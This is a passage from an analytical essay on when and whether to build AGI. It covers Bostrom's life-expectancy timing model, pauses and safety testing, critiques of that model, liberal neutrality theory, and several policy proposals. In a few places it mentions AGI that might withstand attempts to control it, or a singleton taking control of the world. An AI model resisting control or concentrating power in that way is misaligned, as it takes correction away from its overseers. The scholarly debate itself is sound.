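| Years left after a successful launch | Risk of universal death below which launching raises life expectancy |
|---|---|
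| 1,400 | 97% |
| 80 | 50% |
| 60 | 33% |
| 50 | 20% |

If AGI brought better cancer drugs but no cure for ageing, the lower rows would be closer to the truth. Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative because a superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But it is conservative only if rejuvenation works, and nobody has yet rejuvenated an old person.

Bostrom then adjusts the model for how people value their years, and each adjustment changes the threshold substantially. Many people care less about benefits in the distant future, which economists represent with a discount rate. At his middle rate of 3% a year, 40 expected years are worth about 18 years today, but 1,400 are worth only about 33, so the threshold falls from 97% to 44%.

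Superintelligence might also make each year better. If life afterwards were twice as good, the 33 discounted years would count as 65, and the threshold would rise again to 72%. But most people value the first extra decades of life more than the last, so few would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Bostrom's middle setting for this preference makes the value of a life proportional to its discounted, quality-adjusted years raised to the power 0.74, which lowers the threshold to about 61%. That is still an enormous risk, but well below 97%, and most of the difference comes from a discount rate that economists would consider ordinary.

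### How long to wait

Besides launching AGI now or never, developers could delay the launch. Safety researchers may be able to reduce the danger if they have more time, although people will die in the meantime. Bostrom therefore asks how long a delay would be best for people now alive, again considering life expectancy alone first.

Let m0 be the yearly risk of death today (1/40, or 2.5%) and m1 the risk after a successful launch (1/1,400). Suppose that a launch today would have a probability p0 of killing everyone, and that safety work shrinks this probability at a steady rate r. The best waiting time is

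t = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) ÷ (m0 − m1)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, r is 0.105 and the best wait is 9.4 years.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 31 years |
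| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(The entry of 31 years comes from the formula. The table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has 14.3 years there, apparently a copy of the neighbouring cell.)

Most of these delays are short. If safety work goes very fast, researchers soon finish most of it, and if it goes very slowly, waiting achieves so little that people might as well accept the risk while they are alive to benefit. Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is high and safety work is slow but still makes enough progress to be worth waiting for.

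If any delay is worthwhile, the risk remaining at the best time to launch is (m0 − m1) ÷ (m0 + r), whatever the starting risk was. With progress of 10% a year, that is 18.6%. Another year of research would then remove about two percentage points of risk. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, each losing an 81% chance of a very long life, which lowers the average person's chance by about two percentage points. Because these effects cancel, launching at that point is best for people now alive, even with an almost one-in-five chance of killing them all.

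Adjusting for discounting, quality and diminishing value also changes the best delay. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 8 months in the basic model and 2.6 years with discounting. It drops to zero if life afterwards would be twice as good, and rises to 1.1 years once each extra year counts for less than the one before. These delays are all short, but the difference between zero and 2.6 years would matter to a politician.

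### Priority to the worst off

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time. Someone with terminal cancer, for example, can't wait as long for a safer launch as a healthy 20-year-old can. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, would therefore choose an earlier launch date than one based on averages.

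Bostrom rejects the view that a life is complete by about seventy and later years add little. If that view were right, a failed launch would deprive the young of their fair share of life while a successful one would do little for the old, so governments should wait much longer. He argues that old age is unattractive now largely because of illness, loneliness and decline, which rejuvenation would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

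The study is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but weaker evidence that they would gamble with it. People who won't trade two months of life for perfect health may also refuse to risk everything on a new technology. Concern for their grandchildren may make them more cautious still. Bostrom acknowledges this concern but thinks it is roughly offset by young people's concern for their parents and grandparents.

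### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety work will probably progress unevenly. Researchers can study only weaker systems until AGI exists, but then they can probe it, restrain it and use its abilities to speed up their own work. Bostrom calls this a "safety windfall" and expects it to run out as researchers solve the easier problems.

In one of his scenarios AGI is already available, and the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. The first 1.3 years remove almost half the risk, whereas the following five remove less than a quarter of what is left. That is why the best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years whether the risk starts at 20% or at 50%. (In the second case the remaining risk is 26%.)

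Time is therefore worth more after AGI arrives than before. In another scenario, AGI is 20 years away, the starting risk is 20%, and planners could bring the date forward. Their best plan is to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 18.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom summarizes this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly, then being ready to slow down before putting it to general use.

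The length of the pause should also depend on evidence. Bostrom adds a series of safety tests that dangerous systems are more likely to fail. The best policy is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing. This works only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

But someone has to be able to pause at that point. Bostrom prefers that the leading developer voluntarily use up its lead, because such a pause needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He is warier of government moratoriums and warier still of a global prohibition. He lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. For example, work could move to secret military projects, enforcement could turn authoritarian, or a temporary ban could become permanent. Yet he estimates that the leader is only a few months ahead, less than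 the 1.3 years his scenario calls for, so a pause of the right length would usually need an agreement among rivals. He does see room for a limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors verify compliance.

### When future generations count

All these results assume a person-affecting view, on which only the interests of existing people matter. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered everyone who might ever live and reached almost the opposite conclusion. He calculated that each second of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential human lives, even counting only people with biological bodies. Taken alone, that loss seems to be an overwhelming argument for speed.

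Bostrom instead concluded that, for a utilitarian who counts all possible lives, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years. In the timing model with progress of 10% a year, people should stop waiting when another year would remove about two percentage points of risk, whereas Bostrom's 2003 reasoning would justify waiting some twenty million years for the same reduction.

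The two papers are compatible, but they differ in whose interests they count. Bostrom had already written in 2003 that someone who cares about existing people should put more emphasis on speed, because those people need to survive long enough to enjoy the results. The next table varies only whose interests count, using the basic model with a risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year.

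| Who counts | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| People alive now, if they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations | about 20 years | about 6% |
| All future generations, if other disasters have a 0.1% chance each year of ending civilisation | about 38 years | about 1% |

The last row depends on some danger from sources other than AGI, because without it there would be no reason to hurry. Goertzel argues that humanity may destroy itself without AGI. For that risk to justify launching after only 9.4 years for the sake of future generations, the yearly chance of self-destruction would have to be about 2.4%. At that rate, civilisation would more likely than not be gone within 30 years. Some people believe this, but it is a much stronger claim than that the world is dangerous.

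Bostrom regards the person-affecting view as only one part of the truth about ethics, but one worth examining by itself. He also points out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who may live in the distant future. But governments also store nuclear waste with later centuries in mind, and most people would be horrified to hear that everyone would die childless in a hundred years. The middle row is probably closest to what people care about, and even its modest concern for posterity doubles the wait and cuts the remaining risk by two-thirds.

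However, counting all future lives doesn't necessarily favour human lives. Bostrom's 2003 definition of existential risk concerns the loss of "Earth-originating intelligent life", and his larger estimates include simulated minds. Someone who counts happy artificial and human minds equally has no objection in principle to a future with only artificial minds. The person-affecting view permits greater risks of extinction, but it rules out this successionist future because everyone now alive would be dead.

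### Consent and unequal shares

Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the greatest influences on his thinking about AI, finds the timing paper reckless. He accepts that superintelligence could extend lives enormously if it went well. But he objects that the paper leaves out future generations, whom he and many others care about, and that postponing them to later work lets Bostrom disown the conclusion if it upsets anyone. He also doubts that the model describes what existing people want. He thinks the average person would find it absurd to be asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000.

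A defender could answer that such people are confused about their own interests. Häggström calls this paternalism. (Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord devised the reversal test to find out when reluctance of this kind is mere attachment to the way things are.)

The surgery analogy also overlooks consent. A surgeon needs the patient's consent, but no one can consent for eight billion people. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a permanent ban, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. A dying woman who wanted the gamble might object that a majority had no right to refuse it for her. But unlike an ordinary patient, she would be asking to risk other people's lives as well as her own.

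Another objection is that the extra years in the model go to every survivor. Suppose instead that only a tenth of people could get rejuvenation and everyone else lived as long as before. The average would still be 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, and the threshold would be 77%, even though nine in ten people would be risking their lives with nothing to gain. Bostrom acknowledges that the citizens of leading countries might benefit more than others, but he places the question outside the paper's scope. Anyone using his argument to guide policy would have to address it, because the case for taking the risk on everyone's behalf fails if most people can't benefit.

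Death is also the worst outcome in the model, so people who ended up in permanent servitude to a machine or its owners would count as having gained if they lived long enough. Sparrow's account of freedom under a kind master suggests that such a life could be considerably worse than the quality adjustment allows.

Some readers have tested Bostrom's simple model with a thought experiment. In a footnote, Bostrom says that p can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch would be expected to kill. The model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people, with 1,400 years of life for the remaining 3%. Almost everyone would consider the second bargain monstrous, yet it seems better than the first because the survivors could at least have children and humanity could continue.

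Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that, on its stated assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at risks up to 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He said he developed the later models because those assumptions omit so much. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match, and that egalitarians care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. His reply fairly describes what the arithmetic can establish, and the paper says that its analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy". But a hurried minister would remember the abstract's claim that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting".

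### The TESCREAL critique

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres reject the framework for arguing about such numbers. In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, they grouped transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism under the acronym TESCREAL. Extropianism was an optimistic early branch of transhumanism, singularitarians expect superintelligence to transform the world, and cosmists look forward to spreading through space. Rationalists try to reason more accurately, effective altruists try to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future.

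Gebru and Torres argue that these movements overlap, share founders and descend from twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, people who promise an AI paradise and people who warn of an AI apocalypse have much the same effect, because both make AGI seem important enough to justify almost any sacrifice. Meanwhile, companies build what Gebru and Torres call "unscoped systems", which engineers can't properly test for safety because the systems have no defined purpose. People already harmed by biased or polluting systems get less attention.

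The charge about eugenics has some historical basis. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. But an idea's origins don't determine its merits, and a cure for Alzheimer's disease that anyone may accept or refuse has little in common with forced sterilisation.

Several critics object that the acronym groups opposing views together. Ozy Brennan, writing in *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism, complained that it treats different philosophies as one movement and takes thought experiments out of context. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, called it a left-wing conspiracy theory that doesn't account for some of the philosophies being incompatible. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist.

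The critics have the stronger argument on policy. Goertzel wants to build AGI faster and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another self-described transhumanist, wants a worldwide ban, so knowing that someone belongs to the bundle doesn't reveal which law they would support. But the objection to unscoped systems still holds, because it doesn't depend on the acronym or the genealogy. It is also a problem for Bostrom's surgery analogy, since surgeons operate for a particular condition and can say beforehand what would count as success.

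### Transhumanists who might leave AGI unbuilt

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nations should ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They have not given up on transhumanism. Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay, and that they suggest genetically engineering exceptionally intelligent people to help make the transition safe. They want to enhance humans before creating AGI, whereas Bostrom hopes AGI will enhance them.

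The futurist David Wood, who wrote the Transpolitica text on whether to build AGI, is less certain. He weighs the reasons for wanting AGI against two dangers. It might have values at odds with human flourishing, and it would probably withstand any attempt to control it. He thinks a ban might be possible if somebody made a compelling enough case for it. A group of countries could agree on rules, put economic pressure on those that stayed outside, and gradually bring in the rest of the world.

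Wood's main doubt about a ban is where it would begin, since nobody knows which improvement to an existing system would turn it into AGI. In 2021 four DeepMind researchers hypothesized that trial-and-error learning from rewards might be enough to produce general intelligence. Wood calls this a minority view but too plausible to dismiss. If the researchers are right, a ban would have to cover much ordinary research. He thinks there would be wider support for a rule requiring developers to put as much effort into making AI safe and beneficial as they put into making it more capable.

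He suggests that if narrower technologies were enough to cure cancer and deal with climate change, the world might allow limited AI research but prevent anything that could lead to AGI. This wouldn't mean abandoning transhumanism. Transpolitica's planned political programme for the 2020s still listed "Transcendence" as an aim, on the grounds that people can't make progress by staying as they are.

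Bostrom's own model supports Wood on this point. Suppose people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, without AGI. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then expose them to a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does today, and most of them could expect to survive the wait. A government persuaded that ageing is a terrible harm might therefore fund research on ageing and develop AGI more slowly. Bostrom works out how such a breakthrough would change the best launch date, but he doesn't estimate its probability, which may be the most important number for a transhumanist deciding between the two policies.

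## The case for neutrality

Humanists and transhumanists disagree about what makes a human life good, and many on each side want governments to act on their answer. Neutralists think governments should not act on either answer. A neutral state may still ban a dangerous machine or pay for medical research, but it must justify these policies with reasons that citizens can accept whatever they think about ageing, human limits or artificial minds.

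The case for neutrality draws on the example of religious toleration. A state can stop enforcing a creed without deciding that religion is false or unimportant, and it could likewise decline to say whether AGI is worth having.

### Toleration applied to philosophy

The political philosopher John Rawls set out this ideal in a 1985 essay, *Justice As Fairness*. He wanted a democracy's shared principles of justice to be as independent as possible of controversial religious and philosophical doctrines. He described this as applying toleration "to philosophy itself". The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked the same of everyday government. *Justice and human good* quotes him as saying that policies should "be neutral on the question of the good life".

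Rawls thought that free people would always disagree about how to live, because the questions are hard and sensible people answer them differently. He called this the fact of reasonable pluralism. When a government enforces one answer, it acts on behalf of only some of its citizens, using power that belongs to all of them.

Charles Larmore, another leading neutralist, wanted both the state's principles and the justification for them to be neutral, as Rawls did. John Stuart Mill had defended a state that left people's ways of life alone, but because he prized individuality, which many people do not. *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty* explains that Larmore thought Mill's principles were neutral but his justification for them was not.

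### Aim, justification and effect

People who argue about neutrality often mean different things by it. Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality*, distinguishes three senses by what would violate each:

- *Neutrality of aim.* A state violates this if it adopts a policy in order to make some conception of the good life more or less successful. It would do so if it subsidised brain implants to win people over to transhumanism.
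- *Neutrality of justification.* A state violates this if its fundamental reason for a policy is a judgment about the value of some conception of the good life. A ban on AGI fails this test if the reason is that life among superior machines would be degrading. The same ban passes if the reason is that AGI might kill people.
- *Neutrality of effect.* A state violates this if its policy makes one conception more successful than its rivals and it does nothing to offset the difference. If a law made developers pay for all the harm their AI caused, AGI would probably arrive later. That would be a greater setback for people who hope AGI will cure ageing than for people content to die at 85.

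A policy can have a partisan aim but a neutral justification. For example, a government might promote transhumanism only because it expected people who lived longer to pay more tax.

Hardly any neutralists defend neutrality of effect, because almost every law helps some ways of life more than others. Even basic liberties make it harder for boring and unpopular ways of life to survive, since people are free to leave them, and liberals don't think the state owes anyone compensation for that. Rawls claimed neutrality of aim for his theory but not neutrality of effect, and most later neutralists defend neutrality of justification. The fact that a safety law would disappoint transhumanists more than humanists is therefore no objection to their view.

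Patten thinks neutral reasons are too easy to find. A government could establish the majority's church just to strengthen its authority, without judging whether the church's creed was true. It could make superintelligence the national purpose for the same reason. He therefore proposes a fourth sense of neutrality, neutrality of treatment, which requires the state to help or hinder rival conceptions of the good equally. If a town opens a field to every sport, it treats softball and cricket players equally, even if there are too few cricketers for a game.

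His argument for this is about fairness. Suppose a town uses general taxes to build an expensive lacrosse ground and builds nothing comparable for anyone else. Residents who don't care about lacrosse then have less money for the things they do care about. A state that spent billions on AGI because some citizens found the prospect inspiring would treat the others in much the same way. (Spending the money to cure a disease that anyone might catch would be easier to defend.)

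Patten considers neutrality a weighty reason that other reasons can outweigh, and he doesn't extend it to people whose ideals would deny others the chance to live by their own. A neutral state would therefore not owe neutrality to a successionist who wanted machines to replace people without their agreement.

### Disagreement about enhancement and machine minds

A ban on AGI would force researchers to stop, and a public AGI programme would take money from taxpayers who might not want it. The philosopher Gerald Gaus bases his case for neutrality on coercion of this kind. As *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* reconstructs his argument, coercing people is wrong unless someone can justify it, and political power is always coercive.

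In 2010, the philosopher John Basl worked out what neutrality would mean for human enhancement. He considered technologies that might greatly improve memory, extend life or allow a partly digital existence, along with the animal experiments needed to develop them. He defined a policy as neutral if it is consistent with every reasonable conception of the good in a liberal society. Citizens can support it for different reasons. One person might want a carbon tax to improve relations with other countries, and another to encourage research.

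Basl assumes that a state should neither fund nor restrict enhancement research until somebody gives a neutral reason for doing so. He then sorts the familiar arguments:

| Argument about enhancement | Can a neutral state act on it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| It would extend life and reduce disease | Yes | People with very different values want these things |
| It could cause disasters, poison people or widen inequality | Yes | People with very different values want to avoid these things |
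| It is unnatural, repugnant, arrogant or an affront to dignity | No | Reasonable people disagree about all of these |
| It means "playing God" | No | Citizens have different religions or none |
| It could make laboratory animals suffer more | Yes | The law already protects animals according to their capacity to suffer |
| It could give an animal the full moral status of a human | No | The answer depends on a disputed theory of why humans matter |

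The last two rows are relevant to machine minds. Basl imagines a scientist operating on two chimpanzees, one of which can't feel pain. She must anaesthetise only the one that can, and people can agree on this without agreeing about what gives humans their special standing. By the same reasoning, a neutral state could protect an AI system that suffered, but it couldn't declare the system a person equal to any citizen. The comparison is less helpful in practice, because almost everyone accepts that chimpanzees feel pain, but people disagree about whether any machine could.

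Basl's test would disqualify much of the humanist case about AGI as a basis for law. Pope Leo's claim that people flourish through their limits and Ober and Tasioulas's claim that they need worthwhile work both depend on particular accounts of a good life. Sparrow's objection to living at a machine's mercy has a better chance of passing, since liberal neutrality already assumes the value of freedom. Bostrom's hope of longer lives would qualify, because Basl treats longer life as useful to people whatever their goals. Humanists may well doubt that a test with these results is neutral.

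### What officials can know about the future

Some people who don't share Rawls's philosophy reach a similar conclusion because they distrust governments' foresight. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, warns policymakers not to act first and ask questions later. It cites a long history of well-meant but misguided technology policies and argues that AI and its market are unusually complex and changeable. It accepts some regulation but wants rules that work with market incentives.

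*Liberalism Forever*, an essay by Goldstein and Salib that the Institute for Law & AI published in August 2026, develops the argument further. It follows the economist Friedrich Hayek, who pointed out that much of what people know about their own work and wants is tacit, so they couldn't write it down for a planner. People reveal this knowledge when they choose among real products at real prices. A powerful AI might process far more information than any ministry, but it would still need people to make those choices.

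Advocates of neutrality use Karl Marx as a historical example. He saw real dangers in industrial capitalism, such as falling wages and concentrated wealth, and predicted a crisis. Unions, welfare states and new occupations changed the outcome in ways nobody could have planned. No one in the nineteenth century could have guessed that a coal miner's counterpart in the twentieth would be an ultrasound technician. Democracy is useful here because voters can notice that things are going badly and remove the people in charge without knowing the best policy in advance.

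This is a good argument against both an official blueprint for life with AGI and a permanent ban, since justifying either would require predicting the distant future. It is less convincing as an argument for letting companies proceed, because executives aren't obviously better forecasters than officials, and trial and error works only if people survive the errors and can still correct them.

### Capture by believers

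A state that adopts a vision of the future needs people to interpret it, who are likely to believe in it themselves. The Holy Roman Emperor Rudolf II wasted his realm's money on alchemists seeking the Philosopher's Stone, an episode that Lawfare compares with today's hopes for AGI.

Isaac May, a historian of American religion at Yale Law School, takes the comparison with religion literally. In Canopy Forum's *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture*, he applies a test that American courts often use to decide what counts as a religion. It comes from a 1979 case about Transcendental Meditation and asks three questions:

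1. Does the belief system deal with ultimate questions?
2. Does it offer comprehensive answers?
3. Does it have outward signs, such as rituals or clergy?

May applies the test to effective altruists and rationalists. For the first two questions, he points to the theory that our world is a computer simulation and the expectation that AI will bring either paradise or extinction. For the third, he mentions freezing bodies for later revival and pledging to give away 10% of income, which resembles a tithe. He admits that this part of the test is the hardest to satisfy.

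May wants governments to listen to these groups but take their beliefs into account. Policymakers did this during the Cold War, when they received plenty of advice from Quakers and knew that Quakers were pacifists. He worries about "religious regulatory capture", in which members of one community cite one another, run the conferences, sit on company boards and advise the government, while outsiders take them for independent experts. His example is a *New York Times* podcast that introduced the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as an AI researcher without mentioning his ties to effective altruism. May believes such influence draws attention away from harms AI already causes, including pollution and badly paid work. A contributor to The Immanent Frame, a forum on religion and public life, similarly complains that talk of a coming "robot God" distracts from corporate power.

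May's legal test proves less than he suggests. Many people want or fear AGI without believing that they live in a simulation, and the people he groups together disagree with one another about policy as sharply as those whom Gebru and Torres call TESCREAL. More importantly, belonging to a close community doesn't make someone's prediction a matter of faith. If Kokotajlo says that AI will transform the world by 2028, anyone can examine his reasons and later check whether he was right. Neutralists want to keep contested *values* out of law, which doesn't rule out warnings that a machine may kill people, because those are predictions.

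But his argument is a reason against an official vision. If a government made defeating death its national purpose, it would be answering one of the ultimate questions in May's test, and the people who already believed the answer would be the first candidates to run the programme. A government that wrote Leo's "never" into its constitution would have the same problem with different believers. May's remedy of disclosing advisers' affiliations and inviting a wider range of people would help in both cases.

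### What a neutral state would do

A neutral state would let people build AGI, campaign against it or refuse to use it, and would deal with what they did to one another. Its first task would be to forbid identifiable harms, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It might require developers to test whether a model could give such help before releasing it.

It would also make developers liable for the damage their systems cause, to give them a reason to be careful. But liability works badly for the largest harms. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, gives an example in *Before Leviathan Wakes*, a 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional. He imagines somebody using a model from Anthropic, which he values at $800 billion, to carry out a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, far more than a court could take from the company.

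Suppose the chance of such an attack is 1% a year. The expected damage is then $50 billion a year, but the company's expected loss is only $8 billion, because it can lose at most $800 billion. A precaution that removed the risk at a cost of $20 billion a year would be worthwhile for society but not for shareholders. A neutral state therefore needs some rules that apply before anything goes wrong.

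Disclosure would help a neutral government write rules for AI. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, though LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the scope of this duty is legally uncertain. Such reports let officials learn what has gone wrong without having to decide whether AGI is worth having.

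A state that left people's ends to them could still spend money. Patten describes three ways for a state to treat conceptions of the good equally. It can leave them all to private choice, as it does with churches. It can provide services that nearly everyone wants, such as fire brigades. Or it can support many different pursuits in comparable ways, as when a town builds a skateboard park and a swimming pool. For AI, the second approach might mean funding dementia research by whatever method worked best, and the third might mean supporting crafts and human teaching alongside AI laboratories.

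A neutral state can still restrict technology. If the evidence showed that nobody could control a superintelligence, the state could prohibit it for the same reason it prohibits private nuclear weapons. Neutralists and humanists could then support the same ban. They would disagree only once somebody had made superintelligence safe, because neutralists would then have no reason to forbid it.

### Two kinds of liberal

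Ball calls himself a classical liberal with conservative sympathies and regards the state as a "tragic necessity". He opposes pauses, bans, and almost all AI regulation, including rules on algorithmic discrimination. He makes an exception for catastrophic risk, by which he means people using AI to do enormous damage, not AI deciding to kill everyone. He bases this exception partly on the harm itself and the weakness of liability. He also argues that defence is one of the purposes of having a state, and that governments will step in anyway once models can serve as weapons.

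His main reason is his fear that national security officials will try to keep the best AI for themselves, which would give the government an unprecedented tool of tyranny. He wants to define the state's role narrowly before this happens, with private institutions between the government and the AI labs.

Goldstein and Salib also defend liberalism, but they expect much more from the state than Ball does. Their slogan, "liberalism forever", means market economies under democratic government, even in a future with superintelligence and settlements in space. Ball dislikes letting judges and juries second-guess the design of algorithms, whereas Goldstein and Salib consider lawsuits an ordinary way to make companies pay for the harm they cause. Ball also strongly opposes taxes meant to protect workers from AI, since he sees no problem yet. Goldstein and Salib expect that if machines displace most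 workers, voters will demand redistribution and get it, which would leave ordinary people with the money to decide what the machines produce.

They also admit that some institutions would need redesigning. If every AI system had a vote, whoever could afford the most computing power could create enough loyal voters to win any election. They suggest denying the vote to AI systems that only do what their owners tell them, capping AI systems' total share of the vote, or limiting how fast they can reproduce.

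Goldstein and Salib are suspicious of people who want to settle what a good future is before moving towards it. Some philosophers have proposed a "long reflection", perhaps lasting centuries, in which humanity would debate its values before doing anything irreversible. At 3% annual growth, the economy would be more than 360 times larger after 200 years, so a society that wanted to finish the debate before changing would have to stop growing. Goldstein and Salib doubt that a free society could stop growing and remain free.

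They have a similar worry about aiming directly for a near-ideal future. They imagine a small, well-meaning group that seizes power with a 20% chance of success and, if it succeeds, achieves half of the greatest possible value. The expected result is 0.20 × 50% = 10% of that value. Liberal institutions that were certain to achieve 45% would be the better choice, even though they could never reach the higher target.

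The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the kind of argument Goldstein and Salib make. Goldstein and Salib recommend liberal institutions because they expect them to produce the most value, and they say in a footnote that their view "strongly favors" futures with far more, and far richer, beings. Like Mill, as Larmore described him, they defend fairly neutral institutions with a justification that isn't neutral. Someone who thinks eight billion people on one planet is plenty could accept the institutions but would need another reason to do so.

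### Can classical liberals live with superintelligence?

In mid-2026, the political magazine *Compact* replied to Ball in *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'*. Classical liberals want the state to leave private industry alone because competition makes people richer and government intervention can lead to tyranny. But according to the article, AI industry leaders regularly say that their technology may create a permanent underclass, and many believe they are building what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. If they are right, a government that leaves the industry alone is helping to create the all-powerful state that classical liberals fear. Ball had written that, as a conservative, he distrusts "top-down projects to remake the world", and the article replies that superintelligence is such a project.

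Ball answered that he doesn't think a singleton is likely. He compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which changed the world in ways nobody predicted and many people never chose, but turned out for the better. He added that a reasonable person at the time might still have opposed it.

His answer doesn't cover what a classical liberal should do if a singleton did become likely. Goldstein and Salib's essay, which *Compact* wasn't discussing, is more helpful here. They observe that no institution in history has had uncontested military and economic dominance, and that elections, separated powers and individual rights exist partly to prevent it. Democracies have also broken up overly powerful companies, as the United States did with Standard Oil. But this requires a state willing to confront its richest company early enough to win, and such a state fits their liberalism better than Ball's.

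Neutrality about how people should live gives a state a reason to act against a singleton, meaning a single decision-maker with control over the world. A singleton could take away everyone's chance to live by their own values, so the state doesn't have to decide whether life under one would be pleasant. The same reasoning would also rule out the government becoming a singleton itself.

### Aims that many value systems share

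Rawls would make policy even-handed by setting contested values aside. Policymakers could instead let people keep all their values and look for changes that most people would support. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) take this approach in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* to be "somewhat neutral" between ideologies.

"Public Policy and Superintelligent AI: A Vector Field Approach" borrows a term from mathematics, where a vector field is a map with an arrow at every point. In the paper, each point is a political outlook, and the arrow shows how someone with that outlook should change their priorities if superintelligence were coming. Suppose a conservative rates the importance of economic equality at 2 out of 10, a socialist rates it at 7, and the circumstances created by superintelligence add 1 point for everybody. They would move to 3 and 8. They would still disagree about how much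 equality matters, but both could support a policy that moved toward more equality.

The method works only if the arrows form a pattern. If every ideology needed its own arrow, the function would be just a long list. Bostrom and colleagues also exclude advice that nobody would want everyone to follow. For example, even if superintelligence gave two rivals more reason to attack each other, "attack more" would not become a policy aim.

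One aim they derive is *universal benefit*. If somebody built a superintelligence, a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would share the risk, so fairness requires that she also share in the gains. Courts normally compensate people after an injury, but if it killed her, she could not be compensated, and perhaps nobody would be left to pay. She would therefore have to receive her compensation in the futures where things went well.

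Bostrom's later arithmetic on life expectancy gives a rough idea of how much a person would need to gain from an AGI project to come out ahead. If she had 40 years left and the project had a 10% chance of killing her, she would need more than 40 ÷ 0.9, or about 44.4, years of life after a success. If the project gave her nothing, it would shorten her life expectancy by four years. Aiming to benefit everyone put at risk answers part of the objection to Bostrom's 2026 paper that most people might bear the risk while a few enjoyed the rewards.

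Bostrom and colleagues call another aim *epsilon-magnanimity*, after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. If superintelligence made the world extremely rich, a tiny share of its wealth could satisfy many values that are expensive today. Paying each of 7.6 billion people $40,000 a year would cost $304 trillion, several times the world's economic output in 2017. But if the economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, depending on the measure, 5% of output would be enough. That growth would take about six doublings, or roughly two centuries at the past century's pace, though Bostrom and colleagues expect advanced AI to make growth much faster.

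In such a world, whether the powerful gave 1% or 10% would matter much less than whether they gave anything. Policymakers should therefore worry less about making them very generous than about making sure they are not completely selfish. The same applies to other causes. A government that cared only slightly about farm animals might allow factory farming while it was poor, but would abolish it once the cost became trivial. People who are unsure which moral views are correct have a further reason to agree, since they could put some resources toward many of those views at little cost.

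However, this works only for values that compete for money and that few people oppose in themselves. Setting aside 0.1% of world output wouldn't satisfy a humanist who thinks that superintelligence shouldn't exist. Bostrom and colleagues assume that superintelligence is approaching and ask how to govern it. Their list of shared aims also includes "expeditious progress", which covers both fast AI development and policies that make the eventual creation of safe superintelligence highly probable. Leo, Ober and Tasioulas could readily support help for the girl in Azerbaijan, but they would reject expeditious progress.

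## The case for leaving AGI out of governance

A neutral state can pass laws about AGI without taking a view on whether it is worth having. Some critics of the AI industry go further and would drop the concept altogether, because they think it is the wrong thing to organise policy around. Some say AGI is a myth or far off. Others say that talk of AGI mainly helps the companies that want to build it, or that public effort should go into systems that support people and institutions. These claims need separate tests, because talk of AGI could mainly help those companies even if AGI is possible and near.

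### AGI as an illusion

Milton Mueller directs the Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology. His article "AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance" appeared in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* in 2025. An earlier version was a white paper, which Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper?* (2024) introduced. Mueller thinks people who expect AGI to destroy humanity make three connected mistakes:

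1. They treat intelligence as a single general ability that a machine could have in the way a person does.
2. They credit machines with human motives, such as a will to survive.
3. They assume that a clever enough machine would also be powerful.

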